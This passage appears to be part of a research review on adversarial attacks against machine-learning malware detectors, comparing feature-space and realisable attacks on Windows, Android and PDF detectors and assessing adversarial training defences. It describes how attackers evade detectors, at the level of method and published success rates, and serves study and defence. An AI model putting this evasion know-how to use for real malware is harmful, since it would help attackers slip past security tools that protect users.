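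Suppose a linear detector flags any program with a score above 0, and a malicious program scores 1.0. The attacker plans a change that lowers the score by 1.2, to −0.2. If the supporting code raises the score by 0.3, the finished file scores 0.1 and the detector still flags it. With a planned reduction of 1.8, the finished file would have scored −0.5 and evaded the detector. Side effects can also lower the score, because they have no fixed relation to the gradient.

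PGD's projection has no simple counterpart for programs. The attacker generally cannot calculate an addition's side effects exactly before building the file, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

If a feature-space attack has found the lowest score that the feature limits allow, the finished file cannot score lower and will often score higher. If the attack stops just past the class boundary, the file could end up on either side of it. As with rounding, iterative attacks can guard against this by pushing further past the boundary. However, Pierazzi and colleagues note that unnecessary changes make an app more suspicious and errors in building it more likely.

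They also proved that an attack on a real object can succeed only if some permitted change to the vector fools the classifier. Success is guaranteed if the attacker can also turn every permitted vector into a valid object. Attacks on pictures nearly meet this second condition, but attacks on programs usually do not.

A perfect search of the permitted vectors would therefore give an upper limit on the success rate with real files. An ordinary feature-space attack does not give a strict limit, because it can miss vectors that would have worked.

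### Converting once or staying realisable

An attacker can search entirely in feature space and convert the result into a file at the end. The search is fast because each step needs only a gradient. However, the final vector may not match any file, and the closest real file may no longer fool the detector. *CaFA* (2025), a paper on attacks against classifiers of tabular data, adds that feature-space attacks often change many features, or a few features by large amounts. This can make the altered object easier to detect and harder to produce.

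The attacker can instead keep the object realisable at every step. The detector then evaluates only objects the attacker could use, so no successful evasion is lost in a final conversion. But the attacker has to build an object for every candidate and may also have to check that it works.

According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), an attacker who makes far-reaching changes to a program has to run each version in an isolated environment to confirm that it still works, which takes a lot of time. The attacker can skip those runs by making only changes designed not to break the program, but this leaves fewer options.

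Many attacks combine the two designs by taking a gradient step in feature space, converting the result into a real file, and continuing from that file. Each new step can then correct for what the previous conversion lost. According to Demetrio and colleagues, this is worthwhile only if conversion is fast. When the features are hand-designed and no simple rule converts them back into a file, a gradient-free search that tries only real files may work better.

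Pierazzi and colleagues found that in their attack on Android malware detectors, searching for the right changes took almost no time, while building the altered app usually took up to 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. An attack that built an app after each of 50 steps would take 83 minutes at 100 seconds per build and almost 28 hours at 2,000. The number of builds can therefore affect the running time of an attack on real files far more than the number of gradients computed.

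The attack kept the number of builds low by estimating side effects in advance and including them in the feature-space search. Every altered app that was successfully built evaded DREBIN, a linear detector. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the attack software failed. It is also weak evidence about the value of recomputing gradients, because the detector is linear.

The organisers of a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors used the other design in one of their tests. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) explains that the attack had to build a new app for each candidate and run the whole detector on it. The organisers ran many evaluations in parallel to keep the time manageable.

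### A one-shot attack on real programs

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, provide the most direct evidence on single-step attacks that must produce valid programs. They attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs.

Even an attack on a detector that reads raw bytes has to convert vectors back into a file. Neighbouring byte values can have unrelated meanings, so MalConv represents each of the 256 values by eight numbers that it learns during training. A gradient step changes these numbers and usually ends at a point that represents no byte, so the attack has to choose the byte whose numbers are closest. This can undo part of the step, as rounding features to 0 or 1 can.

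Suciu and colleagues compared three versions of MalConv with different training data:

- a small set of about 8,600 programs, similar in size to the data in an earlier study;
- EMBER, a public dataset with 900,000 training programs;
- a production-scale set of 12.5 million programs.

They attacked each version using 400 malicious programs that it had correctly detected. The table shows the share that evaded detection after one gradient step. The permitted amount of change is relative to the smallest amount tested.

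| Permitted change | Small set | EMBER | Production-scale set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

At the largest permitted change, the gradient attack succeeded on about 71% of the 400 programs against the production-scale detector and about 1% against the small one. Random content of the same size never succeeded against any of the three detectors, so the gradient was responsible for the success. Content copied from harmless programs worked better than the gradient against the small detector, succeeding 9% of the time, but it succeeded only 2% of the time against the EMBER detector and 1% against the production-scale one.

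The production-scale version of the detector was the easiest to fool with one step, even though it classified 89% of the test programs correctly, compared with 73% for the small version. A low attack success rate against a detector trained on little data can therefore give a false impression of safety.

Suciu and colleagues suggest that a detector with more training data learns more about byte sequences, which makes a single gradient more informative. They think the small detector had overfitted, so one gradient was a poor guide to many changes at once. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The EMBER version was also a ready-made model, so it may have differed from the others in more than its data.

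Demetrio and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of training data did not seem to matter much for robustness, while the design of the network did. The two findings may be compatible, because they compared dataset sizes on a different network and used attacks that recompute the gradient. More training data could make the first gradient more useful without making much difference to an attack that keeps recomputing it, but neither paper tests this.

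MalConv's design also helps explain why larger changes worked better. Its output depends on at most 128 short stretches of a program, wherever they occur, so enough new content can replace the original stretches that it relied on. The success rates apply only to fairly small programs. In a separate sample of 200 malicious programs, 13% were too large for this attack to work.

A second one-shot attack could change fewer bytes than the first. It succeeded at most 15% of the time against the EMBER version and at most 28% against the production-scale version. When both attacks changed roughly the same number of bytes, the second succeeded 27% of the time against the production-scale version and the first about 20%. The number of changed bytes is therefore an incomplete measure of an attack's strength.

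### The missing iterative comparison

Suciu and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier iterative attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, but none of the programs it produced evaded detection. Some bytes kept cycling through the same values, much as PGD with too large a step can alternate between two points. Suciu's team attributes this to a rule that updated every byte in every round, even bytes that had already reached a good value.

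The one-step attack succeeded up to 71% of the time, while the iterative attack never succeeded. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of a faulty test, and the oscillation supports that reading here. The implementation also differed from the original in one detail. The result shows that iteration can fail when each round includes a conversion, but not that a well-designed iterative attack would do worse than a single step.

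Suciu and colleagues expected that recomputing the gradient after each changed byte would raise the success rate. They did not run that attack, which could take a lot of computation. Even for the attack they tried to reproduce, the worst-case number of gradient computations grows with both the number of changed bytes and the number of rounds.

One-shot changes also failed to transfer between detectors. Suciu and colleagues took programs that had evaded the EMBER version and tested them on the production-scale version, then did the reverse. They used only programs that the second detector had caught before the attack. In each test, at most 2 of 400 programs evaded the second detector, although both detectors had the same network design. By contrast, single-step perturbations often transfer between image classifiers. Suciu and colleagues left the transfer of iterative attacks for later work,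 so their result does not show which kind of attack transfers better between malware detectors.

### Recent tests on vectors and files

*Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) tested both altered vectors and rebuilt programs on one detector. The detector classifies Linux programs from pictures of their bytes, using a neural network combined with a simulated quantum circuit. The attacks used malicious programs from a set of 100 that the detector had not seen in training, and the results count only those it had detected before the attack.

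| Attack | Result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Altered vector | 42.3% |
| PGD, 50 steps | Altered vector | 52.3% |
| FGSM followed by PGD | Altered vector | 78.7% |
| Repeated changes, chosen at random | Rebuilt program | 32.9% |
| Repeated changes, chosen by a learned rule | Rebuilt program | 29.8% |

PGD beat FGSM by 10 points, so iteration still helps on this detector when the attacker can change the vector freely. The combined attack could move each value up to twice as far as the other attacks, so its higher rate does not come from iteration alone.

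El Maouaki and colleagues warn against directly comparing the vector and program success rates. The rates for rebuilt programs exclude any program for which the attack found no safe change or could not produce a valid file, so the success rate over all detected programs could be lower. The vector and program attacks also made different kinds of changes. Both program attacks were iterative and queried the detector up to 200 times per program, so the comparison does not show how well a single gradient step would work after conversion.

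The learned rule did no better than random choice, and the 3-point difference between them was within the normal variation between training runs. The available changes all had much the same effect on the detector, so a better search could gain little. Extra computation helps only if the constraints allow changes that differ meaningfully in their effect.

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a neural network and tested them on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. FGSM transferred better at all eight budgets, with a best success rate of 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for 10-step PGD. These rates include the 11.8% of programs that the random forest misclassified without an attack. At a budget of 0.15, the share of malicious programs that the random forest missed rose from 10.7% to 52.5% under FGSM and to 43.6% under PGD.

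However, the attacks changed 30 summary features freely, and the paper never turned the resulting vectors back into programs. Some of the features are yes-or-no flags, and a small step gives them values that mean neither. Many of the altered vectors therefore cannot match any file. The paper describes its results as an upper bound on transfer and leaves producing valid programs to future work.

The lack of conversion may partly explain why these attacks transferred so much better than those of Suciu and colleagues, but the studies also differ in how they trained their models. In the recent paper, the neural network learned from the random forest's outputs, which should make the two models' decisions more alike, whereas the two MalConv detectors learned from separate datasets.

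*Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) compares attacks of one, two, three and five iterations. It reports success rates both for all attempts and after excluding programs the attack could not improve. On a detector with a small training set, the single-iteration attack had the lowest success rate over all attempts, 87.7%. After the exclusions, its rate rose to 97.2%, and the two-iteration attack had the lowest rate, 93.8%.

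On a detector with a larger training set, three iterations worked best, succeeding in 69.9% of all attempts, still well below the weakest result on the detector with less training data. The detector with more training data was therefore more robust here. Suciu and colleagues found the opposite, but with very different detectors and attacks. The success rates alone do not show whether the altered programs would still work.

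Requiring a valid file can lower an attack's success rate only slightly if the attack respects the file format from the start. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), a paper on defending Windows malware detectors, tested such attacks. Their success rate fell from 29.3% to 24.9% when the altered programs also had to pass validity checks. The checks covered file structure, so a program that passed could still have behaved differently from the original.

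In the 2025 Android competition, the size of the gap varied between detectors. One test altered feature vectors and another altered real apps, each with up to 100 changed features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report how many of 1,250 malicious apps each detector caught. The table converts their figures into the share of initially detected apps that evaded detection after the attack, assuming that no attack led a detector to catch an app it had previously missed.

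| Detector | Type | Detected without attack | Evasion, altered vectors | Evasion, altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Linear | 77.3% | 100% | 95.1% |
| SVM-CB | Linear | 75.4% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| SecSVM | Linear | 75.4% | 92.8% | 84.5% |
| C-PCT | Neural network | 59.6% | 99.6% | 39.5% |
| DeepTrust | Neural networks in sequence | 78.3% | 74.6% | 0.8% |

Evasion was at most about 8 points lower with real apps than with vectors for the three linear detectors, but at least 60 points lower for the two based on neural networks. This may be because each helpful change to a linear detector's features lowers the score by a fixed amount, while a neural network may require the right combination of changes. Finding that combination is harder when every attempt requires building an app.

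The requirement to produce a working app cannot explain the whole gap, because the attackers altering vectors knew which features the detector used and those altering apps did not. Both attacks were iterative searches guided by the detector's score, so the competition provides no comparison with a single-step attack. DeepTrust's result on real apps comes from its own developers, who did not officially enter that part of the competition.

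## Whether training on feature vectors protects against working files

Adversarial training needs many attacked examples, and altering vectors is much faster than altering files. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) timed both on Windows malware. PGD, which alters vectors, took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which changes the program and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, producing 1,500 training examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

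A defender could therefore save a lot of time by training on altered vectors, if the resulting detector also catches altered files. Published test results conflict on whether it does.

### Conserved features

The best evidence that training on feature vectors protects against working files comes from malicious PDFs. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested four PDF detectors in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, record how a document's objects are connected. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a document's content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size.

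They hardened each detector by repeatedly attacking it and adding the altered examples to its training data. The attack on vectors was itself iterative. It changed one feature at a time, from several starting points, to minimise

maliciousness score + λ × squared length of the change

With binary features, the squared length is simply the number of changed features, so λ sets how much the attack avoids extra changes.

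They then tested the detectors with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and uses a sandbox to check that the result is still malicious. The table shows how many of 100 malicious PDFs each detector still caught.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors, conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
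| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, binary features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on feature vectors alone was enough for PDFRate but left a large gap in protection for SL2013 and Hidost. Tong and colleagues mostly closed this gap with conserved features. A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. For example, if a malicious PDF depends on an embedded script, the features that record the script's place in the document are conserved.

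Tong and colleagues found only 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, 7 among Hidost's 961 and 4 among PDFRate's 135 binary features. They changed the training only by forbidding the attack on feature vectors from altering these features. Without that rule, the attack can lower the score by deleting whatever makes the file malicious, so the detector probably learns from many vectors that no working malicious PDF could have.

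Tong and colleagues identified conserved features with an automated procedure. A defender cannot find these features by looking for the ones that best separate malicious from harmless files. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. An expert's guess was also unreliable, because fixing only the features related to JavaScript worked perfectly for SL2013 but let Hidost catch just 53 of the 100 PDFs.

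Conserved features also make a poor detector on their own. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features caught every EvadeML file but misclassified too many ordinary documents, since many harmless PDFs also contain scripts.

The two versions of PDFRate show how much the choice of features can matter. Recording only whether each feature was zero raised the number of PDFs caught from 2 to 100, without adversarial training. This result supports the argument in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that defenders should address evasion in the feature mapping as well as in the classifier, but it covers only one attack, EvadeML.

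### Where training on vectors fails

The results for Android malware were much worse. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained three detectors, Drebin, Drebin-DNN and MaMaDroid, on feature vectors altered either by the greedy search from the PDF study or by adding random noise. They also retrained each detector on real altered apps. Drebin and Drebin-DNN use the same binary features with a linear model and a neural network respectively, while MaMaDroid models the order in which parts of an app call each other.

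Each retraining run used 40 malicious apps, and each test used 100 others. The table covers five of the ten tests and gives the share of altered apps caught in each. The last column is for detectors trained on the same attack they faced in the test.

| Detector | What the attack altered | No retraining | Greedy search on vectors | Noise on vectors | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Code | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
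| Drebin | Permission requests | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Drebin-DNN | Permission requests | 61% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid | App structure, at random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| MaMaDroid | App structure, using statistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Training on feature vectors helped Drebin somewhat, did not help MaMaDroid, and in one case made Drebin-DNN worse by 11 points. Berger and colleagues explain that the attacks on MaMaDroid shift values from some features to others in a pattern that depends on the app. The attacks on vectors changed randomly chosen features, so they could not reproduce that pattern.

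These results do not refute the PDF study, because Berger and colleagues did not hold any conserved features fixed. Doing so might have helped Drebin, but it would not apply directly to MaMaDroid, because Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for binary features.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task. They compared training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, with training on the realistic attack used in the test. The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each classifier still labelled correctly.

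| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples protected against realistic attacks when the two kinds of example were similar. For botnet traffic, their changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.88 and 0.97 on the three datasets, and both changed the same feature most. For Windows malware, the cosine was only 0.39 and the realistic changes were far larger. A similar direction was not enough for text, where the cosine was about 0.9 but the unrealistic examples covered less of the space around the class boundary.

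More computation did not help. The PGD attack on Windows malware already took 100 steps, and quadrupling the number of training examples to 6,000 did not change the result. The problem was that the attack searched among the wrong changes, not that it took too few steps, as in catastrophic overfitting.

Poor transfer may also explain part of the failure on Windows malware. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network. But a different attack that respected many known relations between the features did no better, at 75.8%, and took 36 seconds per example. Enforcing some realistic constraints therefore doesn't guarantee useful training examples, even when it takes almost as long as altering real files.

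### Realistic changes without building files

A defender can also train on the effects of realistic changes without producing the altered files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a type of model used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran.

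They first worked out which changes to a report an attacker could cause without breaking the program. An attacker can add entries of any kind and replace most kinds, but cannot remove any without rewriting the program. Related entries also have to change together. A learning agent then searched for combinations of these changes that fooled the model, and they retrained the model on the results, repeating this cycle 15 times.

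Running every altered program in a sandbox for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years on the equipment used. Directly editing the sandbox reports, which averaged about 1,000 entries, took 45 hours. Each finished model was then tested by training a new agent against it and measuring how often the agent succeeded on programs held out from training.

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
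|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Realistic changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training barely helped, while training on realistic changes stopped almost every attack with no loss of accuracy. Both methods used altered representations instead of rebuilt programs. Their effectiveness depended on whether a working program could have produced the altered report.

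Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. If the best possible attacker with a given set of changes succeeds with probability 1 − p, the model resists that set with probability p. The guarantee depends on how close the search comes to finding that attacker. The evidence is also limited because the malware came from three families and ran without a network connection, and the team confirmed on only a handful of altered runs that the programs still worked.

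### Attacks that were not part of the training

Realistic training examples can also be too narrow. Tong and colleagues tested their hardened PDF detectors on other attacks, including MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. The detectors retrained on EvadeML caught none of the MalGAN examples in most cases, but those retrained on feature vectors with conserved features held fixed caught all of them. MalGAN altered only vectors in this test, but they count it as realistic because an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

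An attack that exploited a fault in how PDFRate extracts features produced similar results. A detector using only conserved features caught none of the files, and numerical PDFRate retrained on EvadeML caught 30%. Binary PDFRate, retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed, caught 98%. Knowing which features to hold fixed therefore helped even when the attack could disguise them.

In the Android study, protection carried over mainly between attacks on the same part of an app. Training Drebin-DNN on attacks that altered permission requests improved its detection of other such attacks by about 20 points. Training it on attacks that altered code lowered its detection of attacks on permission requests by 5 to 7 points.

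*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of variety in the training examples. It hardened seven Android detectors against two attacks that chose from the same set of realistic changes. One was a greedy search that took the change that looked best at each step, and the other was a learned attack that tried many different sequences of changes while it trained. The table gives average attack success after 15 rounds of hardening.

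| Hardened against | Greedy attack succeeds | Learned attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| Learned attack | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Detectors hardened against the learned attack resisted even the greedy attack better than detectors hardened against the greedy attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greedy search repeatedly choosing the same few changes, which left much of the detector untested. The protection was uneven, though, and one detector hardened against the learned attack still missed 51.2% of the malware altered by the greedy one.

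They also tested what happens when an attacker gains new kinds of change. Detectors trained with half of the available changes missed 8.7% of malware altered by the learned attack when it used the same half, and 91.3% when it could use the full set. This seriously limits what near-zero attack success rates show, including those of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, because each rate applies to a particular list of changes and the defender cannot be sure that the list is complete.

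### Defences that looked stronger than they were

A weak test can hide these gaps. In 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi re-evaluated eight Android detectors, five of which add a second model to look for signs of tampering. They measured attack success both when the attacker did not know about the second model and when the attacker accounted for it. The table also gives the share of harmless apps flagged without any attack, which was 3.1% for an undefended network. In these figures, any app flagged by the second model counts as malicious.

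| Defence | Attacker unaware, no limit on changes | Attacker aware, at most 10 changes | Attacker aware, no limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 91.8% | 93.1% | 100% | 5.5% |
| DLA | 94.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 4.3% |
| DNN+ | 61.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 6.2% |
| ICNN | 97.9% | 94.8% | 100% | 10.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.3% | 36.3% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

KDE and DLA look for unusual activity inside the main network, DNN+ adds an extra class for altered apps, and ICNN uses a separate network. None of the four gave much protection against an attacker who knew about the defense. PAD-SMA, which adversarially trains both the main network and a second model, did far better against an unaware attacker, but an aware attacker with no limit on changes still succeeded almost every time.

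In earlier tests, which also set no limit on changes, 15 gradient-based attacks each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time against PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack for binary features succeeded 94.6% of the time, but a version of PGD also reached 79.9% once they had tuned it to the defence and run it for 10,000 steps. Most of the difference may therefore come from running known attacks more carefully. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise earlier evaluations for using few steps, the same settings for every defence, and unsuitable rounding methods.

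The new tests altered only feature vectors, but they show that the earlier tests were too weak to establish that PAD-SMA was robust even in feature space.

### False alarms and upkeep

Defenders also have to consider false alarms, because harmless files usually far outnumber malicious ones. At the rates Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured, scanning 10,000 harmless apps would produce about 310 false alarms with the undefended network and about 1,040 with PAD-SMA. Setting suspicious apps aside instead of calling them malicious lowers PAD-SMA's false-alarm rate to 7.9%, but 4.6% of apps then need further analysis.

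The 2025 Android competition had a much stricter standard. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that the organisers tested a detector's robustness only if it flagged at most 1% of harmless apps. None of the eight detectors in the re-evaluation met that standard, although the data differed and a defender could adjust the detectors' thresholds.

Overall accuracy measures can hide this drawback. After plain vector training, Hidost still ranked malicious PDFs above harmless ones more than 99% of the time, but it caught noticeably fewer malicious files when Tong and colleagues required a false-alarm rate below 1%. Keeping the conserved features fixed reduced this loss. Retraining on EvadeML avoided it, but produced the detector that failed against other attacks.

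Realistic training also varies in how much it reduces detection performance. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found no reduction, but hardening against the learned attack lowered the average F1 score of McFadden and colleagues' seven detectors from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of use. The drop ranged from 1.5 points for a random forest to 17.9 for SecSVM.

Malware changes over time, so detectors need updates, and ordinary updates can undo the hardening. McFadden and colleagues updated their detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. This raised the learned attack's average success rate against hardened detectors over three years from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including altered apps in the updates kept the rate at 0.6%, and the detectors performed almost the same on unaltered apps as an updated ordinary detector. But the attack had finished learning before the updates began, and an attacker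 who kept adapting to the updated detectors would probably do better.
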